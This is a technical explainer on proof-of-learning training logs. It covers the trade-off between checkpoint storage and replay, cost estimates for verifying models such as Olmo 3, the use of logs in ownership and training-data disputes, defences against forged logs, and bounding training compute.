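The trainer has to store the log whether or not anyone checks it, while the verifier uses compute for replay only when it runs a check. A longer checkpointing interval k makes the log smaller but gives the verifier more steps to replay for each segment it checks.

### Storage against replay

Over E epochs of S steps each, the trainer saves

number of checkpoints = E × S ÷ k

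and the storage needed is this number times the size of one checkpoint. A verifier who replays Q segments in every epoch repeats the following share of the training:

share replayed = Q × k ÷ S

Jia and colleagues measure storage against a trainer who saves one checkpoint per epoch anyway. Saving every k steps takes S/k times as much. Multiplying this storage overhead by the share replayed gives

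(S ÷ k) × (Q × k ÷ S) = Q

The interval cancels out. For a given Q, halving the storage doubles the verifier's work.

ResNet-20, the smaller network in the 2021 experiments, has about 270,000 weights. At four bytes each, a checkpoint takes 1.08 megabytes. With 200 epochs of 390 steps and Q = 1, the formulas give:

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Share of training replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
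| 390 (once per epoch) | 200 | 0.2 GB | 100% |
| 130 | 600 | 0.6 GB | 33% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 2.2 GB | 10% |
| 10 | 7,800 | 8.4 GB | 2.6% |
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 0.26% |

These figures are calculations from the published settings, not measurements, and they count only the weights. Including the optimizer state doubles the storage, because momentum adds one number per weight.

The rest of the log is small. Ten million index numbers take about 40 megabytes, and a hash for every batch adds 2.5 megabytes. A trainer who wants to release the data only on request also has to keep a copy of the dataset, which for these 50,000 small images takes another 154 megabytes, nearly three-quarters as much as 200 checkpoints.

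### Whether the log needs extra storage

Jia and colleagues conclude that the trainer needs no extra storage, because replays from one checkpoint per epoch still end well within the reference distance. Their measurements support this as a claim about accuracy. But the table shows that at that spacing, even Q = 1 makes checking take as much computation as training, the most they allow. They also acknowledge, among the scheme's limitations, that it needs considerable storage.

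The problem comes from setting the budget per epoch. A verifier who draws n segments at random from the whole run replays a share of

n × k ÷ (E × S)

A verifier that draws 29 segments has a 95 per cent chance of catching a log with a tenth of its segments uncomputed. It replays 14.5 per cent of the run if there is one checkpoint per epoch, and 0.37 per cent if there is one every ten steps. It can therefore save a good deal of computing without asking for extra checkpoints, if it samples across epochs and accepts the looser tolerance that 390-step segments need. More checkpoints still reduce the share replayed, since the number of checkpoints times that share equals n, the number of draws.

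The comparison with ordinary practice is also a little generous to proof-of-learning, because recovering from a crash or going back to the best version doesn't require keeping all 200 checkpoints. A trainer who keeps only the latest and the best needs about 2 megabytes for weights, compared with 216 megabytes for the log.

Verification can take less time than training. Training steps must run in order, but each replay starts from its own saved checkpoint, so a verifier with 29 machines can replay 29 segments at once.

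### Longer segments in OVIG

Su and colleagues worked out the cost of their scheme for outsourced fine-tuning, using timings from a single consumer graphics card. They modelled a run of a million steps that trains about 25 million of a language model's weights. A committee of five then replays 5 per cent of the segments:

| Steps per segment | Segments drawn | Extra computation | Checkpoint storage |
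|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 1,547% | 90.6 TiB |
| 100 | 500 | 28.9% | 0.9 TiB (calculated) |
| 500 | 100 | 16.7% | 186 GiB (calculated) |
| 2,000 | 25 | 14.3% | 46.5 GiB |

Longer segments also reduce the data the provider has to send each committee member from 8.83 TiB (about 9.7 terabytes) to 4.53 GiB (about 4.9 gigabytes).

Longer segments save both storage and computation here because the committee always replays 5 per cent of the steps, so it draws fewer segments as they get longer. Fewer draws also make cheating harder to detect. A provider who skipped a tenth of the segments would escape about 7 per cent of the time with 25 draws, and practically never with 50,000. The trade-off between storage and computation does hold when the number of draws is fixed. If the owner kept 25 draws but used 100-step segments, each member would replay only 0.25 per cent of the run, but the provider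 would have to store twenty times as much.

Subtracting the committee's checking hours from the totals leaves mainly the time the provider spends on logging, which involves hashing and committing to checkpoints. By this calculation, logging adds about 0.3 per cent to the training time with 2,000-step segments and 5 per cent with 100-step segments. With one-step segments, logging takes about five times as long as training, because committing to a checkpoint takes roughly 0.6 seconds and a training step only 0.12.

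The headline figure of 14.3 per cent may be too low, because five members who each replay 5 per cent of the steps repeat 25 per cent of a run between them. The dollar costs that Su and colleagues give are closer to 25 per cent. They put the committee's bill at $6.20, which would buy about nine hours of computing at the hourly price implied by their one-step figures, or 27 per cent of the 33-hour run. However, their table of running times lists only 4.6 hours for the committee. Either way, checking takes much less computing than training again, and a single trusted verifier would need only about a fifth as much as the committee.

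The storage figure depends heavily on the kind of training. The provider updates only a small part of the model and uses an optimizer with no state to save. If it trained all four billion weights with Adam, each checkpoint would take about 48 gigabytes, and the 501 checkpoints would take about 24 terabytes. Su and colleagues also don't count the one-time work of calibrating the tolerance, which SciCheck includes.

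### The cost of a reference run

SciCheck takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation in total as training the model once. Most of this goes to the verifier's reference run, which has as many steps as the trainer's run. The verifier uses the reference run to calibrate the tolerance and to train a "judge", a second neural network for detecting unusual patterns in the gradient statistics the trainer reports.

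The replay itself is quick. Across all the network sizes that Nguyen and colleagues tested, replaying ten segments took between 0.32 and 1.40 seconds. For the networks with about 300,000 weights, the timings were:

| Network | Training once | Full verification | Replaying ten segments | Replay time as share of training time | Share of steps replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer | 24.8 s | 51.6 s | 0.38 s | 1.5% | 1.5% |
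| Convolutional | 7.0 s | 12.0 s | 0.88 s | 12.6% | 12.0% |
| Autoencoder | 6.2 s | 14.6 s | 0.34 s | 5.5% | 5.0% |

The two percentage columns are calculated. They nearly agree, so the formula for the share replayed predicts the actual computing time well, at least for small networks on one chip. Loading checkpoints and comparing weights added little time.

A verifier can use one reference run to check several submissions that share a recipe, which reduces the compute needed per submission. In the experiments, each verifier checked 60 runs with one reference run. The saving may be smaller in ordinary use, because if a scientist changes the recipe after a rejection, the verifier needs a new reference run.

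It's also doubtful that the judge is worth the extra computation when checkpoints are available. Replay alone was as accurate as the two checks together for the multilayer network and the autoencoder, and slightly more accurate for the convolutional network. Without the judge, a verifier would still need some honest training to set the tolerance, but perhaps not a full run, since OVIG needs only a few segments for this.

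### Deleting checkpoints during training

In SciCheck, the trainer deletes the segments that were not drawn after each epoch, so the disk holds at most one epoch of checkpoints plus the segments drawn so far.

Nguyen and colleagues calculated the savings from the size of a real checkpoint:

| Network | Keeping everything | Deleting after each epoch | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer | 2,312 MB | 140 MB | 17 times |
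| Convolutional | 292 MB | 60 MB | 5 times |
| Autoencoder | 697 MB | 74 MB | 9 times |

The saving is smallest for the convolutional network because its run is the shortest. Its log has only 83 segments, so the ten drawn ones are a large part of it. In a run with thousands of segments, the drawn ones would add little to the space needed for one epoch.

Deletion requires a separate decision for each segment, as described earlier, and also limits the log to a single check. If a second verifier wants to sample different segments a year later, the trainer no longer has them. The method therefore suits a reviewer who checks the run as it happens better than an owner who keeps a log in case of a lawsuit.

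### What the 1.3 per cent figure covers

Choi and colleagues state that their methods for verifying training data can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the original run's computing. This figure covers a set of screening tests and doesn't include any replay.

The tests use the fact that a model usually fits the examples it has just trained on better than other examples. For each segment, the verifier takes 1 per cent of the examples that the trainer says it used and computes the model's loss on them at the checkpoints before and after. It also computes the loss on equally large samples of held-out data and of training data from the whole run. That makes four sets of losses, and computing a loss takes about a third as much work as a training step on the same example:

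4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3%

For this price the verifier gets some evidence about every segment, which replay can't offer without repeating the whole run. But the tests may only raise a suspicion. The full protocol then has the verifier replay the suspicious segments along with a few chosen at random, at a cost of

segments replayed ÷ segments in the run

In the main experiment, the trainer saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of an 18,000-step run. Replaying one of the 18 segments therefore takes 5.6 per cent of the original computing, more than four times the 1.3 per cent needed for all the screening. Screening can reduce the computing needed for replay by directing it to the right segments, but a computing budget of 1.3 per cent would not cover replaying even one segment of this run.

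### A log for a large language model

The networks discussed so far all cost far less to train than a large language model trained from scratch. Olmo 3 is a useful example of such a model because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports repeating the smaller version's main training stage, which is 1.41 million steps long, on Google's TPU chips.

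A checkpoint needs about 12 bytes per weight: four for the weight and eight for Adam's two running averages, all stored as 32-bit numbers. The SciCheck logs fit this estimate, since their 292 megabytes for 83 segments come to about 12 bytes per segment for each of the network's roughly 300,000 weights. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps is realistic, since Ai2 did so for an earlier model, according to the model card *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*.

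| | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the main stage | 5.93 trillion | 5.5 trillion | Reported |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 7,700 | 1,960 | Reported |
| Training steps | 1.41 million | 656,000 | Reported; calculated for the larger model |
| Size of one checkpoint | 84 GB | 384 GB | Calculated |
| Checkpoints | 1,410 | 656 | Calculated |
| Total storage | 118 TB | 252 TB | Calculated |
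| Replaying one segment | 151 GPU-hours | 1,190 GPU-hours | Calculated |
| Price at $2 per GPU-hour | $300 | $2,400 | Calculated |
| Share of the run in 29 segments | 2.1% | 4.4% | Calculated |

At the hourly price that Ettinger and colleagues use for Nvidia's H100 chips, checking 29 segments would cost about $9,000 for the smaller model and $69,000 for the larger. The trainer would also have to send the verifier about 15 terabytes of checkpoints for the larger model, even if the verifier compared only the weights at the end of each segment. Keeping the smaller model's training text adds about 24 terabytes to its log.

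The 2021 method of budgeting per epoch doesn't work for a run like this, because the model trains on most of its text about once, so the whole run is roughly one epoch. Saving once per epoch would save only the finished model, and Q = 1 would mean checking one segment out of 1,410. The verifier has to set the number of segments to draw for the whole run.

#### The cluster needed for a replay

A verifier can use fewer chips than the trainer, as long as they have enough memory in total. Training takes roughly 16 bytes per weight, including gradients. For the larger model this is 512 gigabytes, which requires seven H100s with no allowance for the intermediate results of each step. Sixteen would be a more practical minimum. At the published speed per chip, sixteen H100s would take about three days to replay a segment, compared with 70 minutes for the 1,024 chips that Ai2 used for most of the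 run. A single server with eight H100s could replay a segment of the smaller model in about 19 hours.

These times assume that each chip works as fast in a small cluster as in a large one. Amirkhanyan and colleagues have some evidence for this. They lost three-quarters of their chips late in the run and continued on the rest with the same batch size, and the speed per chip changed by no more than 1 per cent. The remaining cluster was still large, so the result may not hold for a single server. The verifier also has to allow for the different number of chips when calibrating the tolerance.

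Amirkhanyan and colleagues also had to replay 127 steps from a checkpoint after a machine failed during the next stage of training. The losses logged during the replay matched the originals to three decimal places. This is encouraging for replay on the same kind of hardware, but matching losses are weaker evidence than matching weights.

#### Choosing the interval

Ai2's experience with the earlier model also suggests that a trainer should decide how often to save checkpoints before starting. After the original run, Ai2 trained the model again from the same starting weights to produce checkpoints for the first 37,000 steps. The *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* card says these checkpoints aren't identical to those from the original run, because training is not deterministic. They would therefore be of little use for filling gaps in a log.

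If a is the cost of keeping one checkpoint, b the cost of replaying one step and T the number of steps in the run, the combined cost is

T ÷ k × a + n × k × b

This is lowest when storage and replay cost the same, which happens at

k = √( T × a ÷ (n × b) )

For the smaller Olmo model, b is about $0.30. Suppose keeping an 84-gigabyte checkpoint for a year costs $20, or about two cents per gigabyte per month. With 29 draws, the best interval is about 1,800 steps, and storage and replay each cost about $16,000. The training stage itself would cost about $430,000 at the same price per GPU-hour. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone will check the log, the expected cost of replay falls and the best interval grows to about 5,700 steps. The tolerance may still require segments shorter than the interval that costs least.

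A trainer that can repeat its own run bit for bit can avoid much of this trade-off. It can publish a hash of the weights and optimizer state every ten steps but store a checkpoint only every 1,000. When the verifier draws a ten-step segment, the trainer starts from the nearest earlier checkpoint and recomputes the missing one, whose hash will match the published hash. The verifier then replays only ten steps, but the trainer has to recompute up to 1,000 for each draw, and making the training exactly repeatable may also slow it down.

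## Using the log in an ownership dispute

Suppose company A releases an image classifier in June. In August, company B starts selling a model with the same weights and says it trained the model itself. A has a training log timestamped in May. The two companies take the dispute to an arbiter, such as a court's expert, who acts as the verifier.

### What the arbiter can conclude at each step

1. **Compare the two models.** If the files have the same hash, the weights are identical. If not, the arbiter measures the distance between them. Independently trained copies of ResNet-20 were about 71 apart in the 2021 experiments, so a distance of 1 or 2 would be very hard to explain without copying. This step can show that the models have a common origin, but not who copied whom.
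2. **Check the signature and timestamp.** If both are valid, whoever holds A's key had this log in May. That doesn't show that the training took place. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a similar chained record for valuing training data, makes the same distinction: its checks can show that the record is intact, but not that anyone carried out the training correctly.
3. **Check that the log leads to the disputed weights.** The segments have to join up, and the last one has to end at the model in dispute. Otherwise the log describes some other model, however well it replays.
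4. **Check the starting weights.** They should look like a fresh random draw or come with an accepted log of their own. If A started from someone else's model, A can claim only the training it added.
5. **Draw segments and replay them.** If 29 random segments pass, the arbiter can be fairly confident that the logged data and settings reproduce most of the run. If one fails, and the tolerance was sound, A's log doesn't support its claim. That doesn't make B the trainer.
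6. **Ask B for its log.** B may not have one. That counts against B only a little, because ordinary checkpoints leave out much of what a replay needs and an honest company may have kept nothing else.

The hardest case is when B also produces a log that passes. Two independent runs don't end at identical weights, so at least one of the logs is false or copied. If the logs are the same, the earlier timestamp is good evidence of who had the log first. If they differ, replay hasn't settled the dispute, and the arbiter has to rely on the timestamps and ordinary evidence such as invoices for computing time, emails and witnesses.

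A log that A first committed after the dispute began would be worth much less. In a related case reported by the National Law Review, someone claimed copyright in an AI-generated image and tried to prove the creative process by simulating it afterwards. The Beijing Internet Court found the simulation insufficient, partly because it didn't reproduce the original prompts, and an appeal failed.

Even a perfect log may not identify the legal owner. If a customer hires a cloud provider to fine-tune a model, the provider does the training and keeps the log, but the contract probably gives the model to the customer. An employee who copies the company's entire log also has everything needed for a replay. Only the signature and timestamp would distinguish the company's claim from the employee's.

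### Defining a secure scheme

The log is useful against B only if someone who has just the final weights can't easily make another one. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines this requirement formally, using an honest verifier (such as a court or patent office), a party that trained the model and a party that stole it. Its training record is much like a training log, with the added assumption that the numerical noise between saved models stays below a fixed bound. The scheme is secure if the verifier can tell the two parties' records apart and does not approve the thief's false record instead of the honest one.

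Chang and colleagues measure each party's effort by running time on the same machine. Like Jia and colleagues, they require only that a thief can't produce a passing record with less effort than honest training takes, because a thief with unlimited time could find one.

This definition assumes that the verifier sees both records, so it doesn't directly cover a dispute in which only the thief has a log. Chang and colleagues also allow the thief to know the training data and the random seed. Jia and colleagues gave the thief the weights, data and settings, but not the batch order, the seeds or any other source of randomness in the original run. A scheme that a leaked seed would break could therefore meet Jia and colleagues' 2021 standard but fail the later one.

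### The 2021 argument

Jia and colleagues argued that B would have to work backwards from the final weights, and that this would take at least as much computation as training. A training step is easy to compute forwards because the gradient depends on the earlier weights, which the trainer knows. B would have to recover those weights from the later ones, and nobody has a formula that does this for a deep network. B would instead have to guess them numerically and check each guess by computing a gradient, which is most of the computation in a training step. Going back through 78,000 steps would therefore take at least 78,000 gradient computations.

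B might try to save work by taking fewer, larger steps. Jia and colleagues tested this on LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, by going back 50 steps in 35 trials. At learning rates above 0.0001, the reproduction error grew quickly after a few steps. On the two larger image classifiers, the normalized errors were 0.048 and 0.016, compared with 0.001 and 0.002 for honest single-step replays.

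Those errors are far above honest drift but far below 1, the value for unrelated models. An arbiter would therefore reject these logs if the tolerance were close to the honest error, but accept them if it were near the top of the range that the 2021 rule allows.

#### Entropy in the reverse direction

Jia and colleagues also extended their entropy theorem to backward steps. Going forwards, each step adds H(z), the uncertainty from hardware and software noise. Going backwards, the gradient is uncertain as well, because different earlier weights and batches could have led to the same later weights:

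H(earlier weights | later weights) = H(z) + H(learning rate × gradient | later weights)

The vertical bar means "given". Jia and colleagues conclude that the backward direction is at least as uncertain as the forward one. Over thousands of steps, B would have practically no chance of finding the exact path A's training took.

The equation is a simplification. Once the later weights are known, the gradient and the noise depend on each other, so their combined uncertainty can be smaller than the sum of their separate uncertainties. A more serious gap in the argument is that B doesn't need A's path. Any path that passes would do, and greater uncertainty suggests that more such paths exist. The entropy result therefore supports the claim that B can't recreate A's log, but it provides little evidence about whether B can make a different one. On that question, Jia and colleagues rely on the amount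 of computation each backward step requires.

#### The starting weights

B's path would also have to start from weights that pass the test for random initialization. Jia and colleagues trained each classifier for 50 steps, worked back 50 steps and tested the resulting weights. The lowest p-value was about 10⁻²⁸ for ResNet-20 and too small to distinguish from zero for ResNet-50, both far below the 0.01 needed to pass. This is strong evidence that the procedure they tried doesn't reach weights that pass, but another procedure might.

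#### A conjecture, not a proof

Jia and colleagues conjectured that reversing a training run with numerical root-finding, the guess-and-check approach described above, always takes at least as much computation as training the same model. They knew of no way to prove this.

The conjecture covers only that approach. In the paper's abstract, Jia and colleagues say their analysis and experiments show that the conclusion holds for anyone trying to make a false log. Their evidence doesn't support that broader claim.

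Nguyen and colleagues note that later researchers produced logs that pass the check with less computation than honest training requires. The conjecture could still be true, but an arbiter can't treat a passing replay as proof of ownership.

### Defences against forged logs

#### Committing early

The simplest defence is for A to publish commitments while it is still training. If A posts a Merkle root after each of 200 epochs, as in SciCheck, it will have 200 timestamps spread over the whole run. B can't make a log from the final weights until those weights exist, so even if its log passes replay, it won't have matching timestamps from during the run.

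This defence doesn't depend on how much computation it takes to make a log, which makes it especially useful in ownership disputes. It doesn't protect A from an insider who copies each checkpoint as it appears and commits to it at about the same time. It also does little to show whether A is lying about how it trained the model, because A chooses what it commits to from the start.

#### Deriving the seed from the data

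Choi and colleagues propose taking away most of the trainer's freedom to choose the starting weights and data order. The trainer hashes every example in the dataset, combines the hashes with a 32-bit number of its own choice, and hashes the result:

seed = H(H(example 1), H(example 2), …, H(last example), chosen number)

A public generator turns the seed into the starting weights and the data order. Changing one bit of one example produces an unrelated seed, which changes both, so the trainer can't fix the order first and then design data to fit it. The chosen number allows several runs on the same data. It has about 4.3 billion possible values, so the trainer can choose among many starting points but can't design one.

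The arbiter can recompute the starting weights and require an exact match. This is much stricter than a statistical test of whether the weights look random, and it avoids the false rejections that such a test can cause. The arbiter needs only the hashes of the examples to recompute the seed, although a replay still requires the examples themselves.

The trainer has to adopt this method before the run starts, so it can't help with existing models. It also requires at least two checkpoints per epoch, because the arbiter's statistical test identifies only the segment an example belongs to, not its exact place in the order. Choi and colleagues say the method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the trainer doesn't know all the data in advance.

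#### Checking every segment for memorization

The screening tests of Choi and colleagues compare losses in every segment, including those the arbiter doesn't replay. For each example they define

memorization = average loss on held-out examples − loss on this example

If A trained on the logged batches, memorization of each batch should be highest at the first checkpoint after it was used, then fade gradually. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 and the Pythia language models, and it was clearer in the larger models. If a log joins two unrelated runs, the checkpoints after the join show no memorization of the data from before it.

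The same measurements give an estimate of how much of the logged data the trainer skipped. By definition, 10 per cent of held-out examples fall in the bottom tenth for how much their memorization rose during the segment. Far fewer of the examples used in training should fall there. If the trainer secretly left out half the logged examples, that half should behave like held-out data, so about 5 per cent of all the logged examples would land in the bottom tenth. The estimate is

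share skipped ≤ 5% ÷ 10% = 50%

In tests on GPT-2 with 1 per cent of the data, this method consistently distinguished complete segments from those with missing examples, even when only 5 per cent were missing. A high value is a reason to replay the segment, but it doesn't prove cheating, because the estimate is an upper limit.

#### What nobody has proved

Choi and colleagues reported in 2023 that their methods together dealt with every published way of forging a log, but they called the methods "not provably robust". They tested the memorization checks, but for the seed they rely mainly on a theoretical argument that treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real function is. They say only that finding a useful starting point may be extremely hard.

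In the experiments, memorization was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. The tests also don't catch small amounts of undisclosed data or small direct changes to the weights. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues prove that making a false log must take as much work as training.

### Imitations and fine-tuned copies

Jia and colleagues state two limits on the log as protection for a model. It can't prevent copying, because it is only a record, and it can't connect a model to an imitation trained on that model's outputs. B could make such an imitation by sending A's model many inputs and training its own network on the answers. If B kept an honest log of that training, the log would pass every check, because B did train the imitation. The replay wouldn't show whether B was allowed to use the answers.

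The log still protects A if B claims that A's model is the copy, because A can produce a log with an earlier timestamp.

Fine-tuning is different, because B starts from A's weights. If B admits this, a chain of logs can show that A did the earlier training. If B denies it, A's log doesn't end at B's model, so replaying it can't show that B's model came from A's.

A's record of the data order may still help. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that language models memorize recent training data better than older data. A samples its training examples and measures the probability B's model assigns to each one. If B's model comes from A's, the examples A used later should tend to get higher probabilities. If B trained independently, the probabilities should be unrelated to A's random order.

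The test is sensitive because A can use many examples. With 100,000 of them, a correlation of about 0.018 would occur by chance about once in a hundred million tests. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the method on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower.

Unlike a comparison of weights, this test can also show who copied whom, if A committed to its data order before B's model existed. B's model would be very unlikely to match A's random order unless it came from A's run. Without an early commitment, A could have chosen the order afterward to fit B's model.

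A second version needs only text that B's model has written. A repeats a small final part of its training, such as the last 1 per cent, with the data in a different order, and checks whether the original model assigns a higher probability to B's text than the retrained models do. This can work with a few hundred tokens, and A's log already holds the checkpoints needed to start the retraining. These results weaken the 2021 limit for fine-tuned copies. They don't resolve whether A could identify an imitation that learned only from outputs, since the 40 or so models all started from the original weights.

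### Watermarks and dataset inference

Watermarks, which the owner plants during training, and dataset inference start from the suspect's model instead of the owner's records. In *CHIP* (2025), for example, the owner gives the authority a digital "passport", a certificate, a signature and a replacement for some of the network's layers. The authority installs the replacement layers in the suspect model and runs four tests, including checks that the model is still accurate and that it contains the signature.

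Dataset inference needs no planted mark. The owner compares the suspect model's performance on the owner's training data with its performance on similar data that the owner held back. If the model does noticeably better on the training data, it probably learned from that data, directly or through a copy. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that the method only works if the held-back data stays secret. This is awkward in court, where the other side will want to examine that data.

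*Membership is Ownership* (2026) applies a related idea to diffusion models, which generate images. Its test requires the suspect model to show signs of having memorized a private set of the owner's images. The owner's model must also reconstruct those images significantly better than public reference models. Without the second condition, images that any good model reconstructs well could look like evidence of copying.

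| | Proof-of-learning | Watermark | Dataset inference | Data-order test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it can connect | One exact model to a recorded run | A suspect model to a planted mark | A suspect model to the owner's data | A suspect model to one training run |
| Changes to training | Logging only | Planting the mark | Holding back some data | None if the data is shuffled |
| What the owner must reveal | Checkpoints, settings and sampled data | The mark or its key | Training data and secret held-back data | Training examples and their order |
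| Can it work on a fine-tuned copy? | Only through a chain of logs | Yes, if the mark survives | Yes, if enough memorization survives | Yes, in most of the tests so far |

A watermark or dataset inference might show that B's model came from A's, and a log committed during training could then support A's claim to have trained the original. Dataset inference alone is weaker evidence of ownership when the data is public, because two companies may have trained on it independently.

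General similarity in behaviour is less reliable than any of these. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more like each other than a fine-tuned model behaves like its original.

### Disputes over training data

A training log can also be used as evidence when someone says a company trained on their medical record, photograph or book. If the company's own log lists the item, that is strong evidence that the company used it, but the item's absence from the log is much weaker evidence that the company didn't.

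The usual evidence for such a complaint is a membership inference test, which looks for signs that a model has seen a particular record. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) proposed in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* that a company could answer with a "proof of repudiation", a log showing that it could have reached nearly the same model without the record. They made such logs for at least 98.8 per cent of the training examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8 per cent of those in CIFAR-10, even though all these examples had been in the training data.

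Kong and colleagues conclude that a positive membership test doesn't settle the matter. But their result also undermines the company's reply. Suppose an innocent company can always produce a passing log, and a company that used the record can do so 98.8 per cent of the time. The log then changes the odds by a factor of only

100 ÷ 98.8 ≈ 1.01

An arbiter who began at 50 per cent would end at 50.3 per cent, or at about 53 per cent with the CIFAR-10 figure.

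The exception was records that were very different from the rest of the data. Kong and colleagues couldn't produce valid logs for these, and they proved that doing so is impossible for simple linear models. A passing log may therefore be more informative about a very unusual record than about an ordinary one.

The same problem affects claims to have deleted someone's data. If a person withdraws consent, a company may have to remove the influence of that person's data from its model, which researchers call machine unlearning. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that different datasets can lead to almost the same weights, so neither the weights nor a log that passes verification can prove that the company retrained without the data. It predicts that methods for forging logs and methods for detecting forgeries will keep improving in response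 to each other.

#### How much the tolerance matters

The calculation above assumes that the arbiter accepts the logs with substituted data, but a stricter arbiter might reject them. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors in such logs with honest drift, replaying one training step at a time on four small networks ranging from 1,601 weights to 5.7 million.

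Replacing every example in a batch in the log produced an error at least 10,000 times the largest honest error with 32-bit or ordinary 16-bit numbers, and about 100 times the largest honest error with bfloat16. An arbiter with a well-calibrated tolerance would catch all of these replacements.

Replacing a single record is the most important case, since a complaint often concerns one person's record. It was also harder to detect, because each example contributes only a small part of the average gradient (1 per cent in a batch of 100). With bfloat16, the resulting error was sometimes about as large as honest drift and sometimes ten times larger. At higher precision, it ranged from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times honest drift, depending on the record and the stage of training.

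Suliman and colleagues conclude that an informed verifier can detect the existing methods, but they acknowledge that the tolerance is hard to choose. In one test, replaying on the original type of chip gave errors of about 10⁻⁸, while switching between two types in deterministic mode gave errors of about 10⁻⁶. An arbiter who calibrated only on same-chip replays would reject an honest log replayed on the other type. Allowing for both cases would require a tolerance about 100 times as large, which would make it easier for a substituted record to pass.

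Baluta and others take a stricter position, that the arbiter should always insist on exact replay. Suliman and colleagues think this may be necessary for medical models but is unrealistic as a general rule. Exact replay would expose every substitution method they examined. They conjecture, without proving it, that finding valid substitute data with exactly the same effect may be computationally infeasible, even for simple models.

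*The Measure of Deception* (2025) offers a theoretical reason to think that such substitutes are rare. It bounds the share of possible data that would pass with an error of at most ε by roughly

ε^((d − r) ÷ 2)

where d is the number of values in the data and r is, loosely, the number of directions in which changing the data barely affects the gradient. If ε is 0.0001 and d − r is 100, this is 10⁻²⁰⁰. An honest company would therefore almost never log the wrong data and pass by accident. The result gives much less protection against someone who designs the data deliberately.

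A company that expects disputes can make its log more convincing by committing to the full dataset before training and deriving the seed from it. The company then can't substitute other data after a complaint arrives. But Choi and colleagues say their checks can't yet detect copyright violations, because a company could train on a small amount of extra data without listing it.

### Courts and registries

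No court or registry is known to have used a proof-of-learning. Courts have decided disputes over copied models by other means. In March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for the video company Douyin against Yiruike, which operates the camera app B612. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* reports that both apps had a model that turned users into animated characters. The court compared the models' architecture and the data in their convolutional layers and found them nearly identical. Yiruike did not provide evidence of substantial differences.

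The court protected Douyin's model under unfair competition law, not copyright law, partly because Douyin had invested heavily in developing it. A training log could support such an argument, since it documents the computation behind a model, but the court's reported reasoning doesn't mention replay. In September 2025, China's Supreme People's Court included a dispute over model weights in its list of typical unfair competition cases, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*. Chinese courts use these lists to apply the law more consistently, so weight comparisons may become familiar evidence before log replays do.

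## Using the log to back a claim about compute

A client who pays a provider to train a model needs a lower bound on the compute used, to check that the provider did at least the work it charged for. A regulator who limits the size of training runs needs an upper bound, to check that a developer did no more than it reported.

Replay supports the lower bound much more directly. When a segment passes, the verifier has evidence that someone ran those training steps, which take a known amount of computation. But the log doesn't show computation that the trainer left out. Suppose a developer with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips hands over an honest log of a run like the main stage of the smaller Olmo 3 model, which takes about 214,000 GPU-hours. The chips can supply 8.76 million GPU-hours in a year. Even if every segment passes, the regulator learns nothing about how the chips were used for the other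 98 per cent of that time.

### From training steps to operations

Limits on training compute usually count operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. A log doesn't list operations, but the verifier can estimate them from the size of the model and the amount of data. For a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, the usual rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

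Running the model forwards takes about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Computing the gradient takes about four more, because the chip must calculate how the loss depends on both the inputs and the weights of each layer.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, as trained by Choi and colleagues | 124 million | 8.8 billion | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ |
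| Olmo 3, smaller model, main stage | 7 billion | 5.93 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Olmo 3, larger model, main stage | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |

Choi and colleagues also note that a verifier who has confirmed the training data can derive the compute from the size of the dataset.

The smaller Olmo run has 1,410 segments of 1,000 steps. Each step processes about 4.2 million tokens, so one segment takes about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations. Replaying 29 randomly chosen segments directly confirms about 5 × 10²¹ operations. It also gives a 95 per cent chance of catching a log with a tenth of its segments uncomputed, provided that no uncomputed segment passes replay. The verifier can therefore infer a lower bound of nine-tenths of the total, or about 2.2 × 10²³ operations.

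The factor of 6 doesn't suit every model. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights on each token, so the verifier should count only those weights. If the provider trains a small part of a model and freezes the rest, the factor falls to between 2 and 4, because the frozen weights need no gradients of their own. The rule also leaves out part of the work of attention, which matters more for long texts, and it counts a 16-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, although the 16-bit operation uses fewer computing resources.

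Counting operations and counting chip-hours can also lead to quite different estimates of a run's size. At the published speed of 7,700 tokens per second, each chip in the smaller Olmo run performed about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Shavit puts an H100's peak at 10¹⁵ operations per second, about three times as many. A regulator who knows only how long the chips were busy would have to assume they might have run at peak speed, and so allow for a run about three times as large as the real one.

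### Paying a provider for its work

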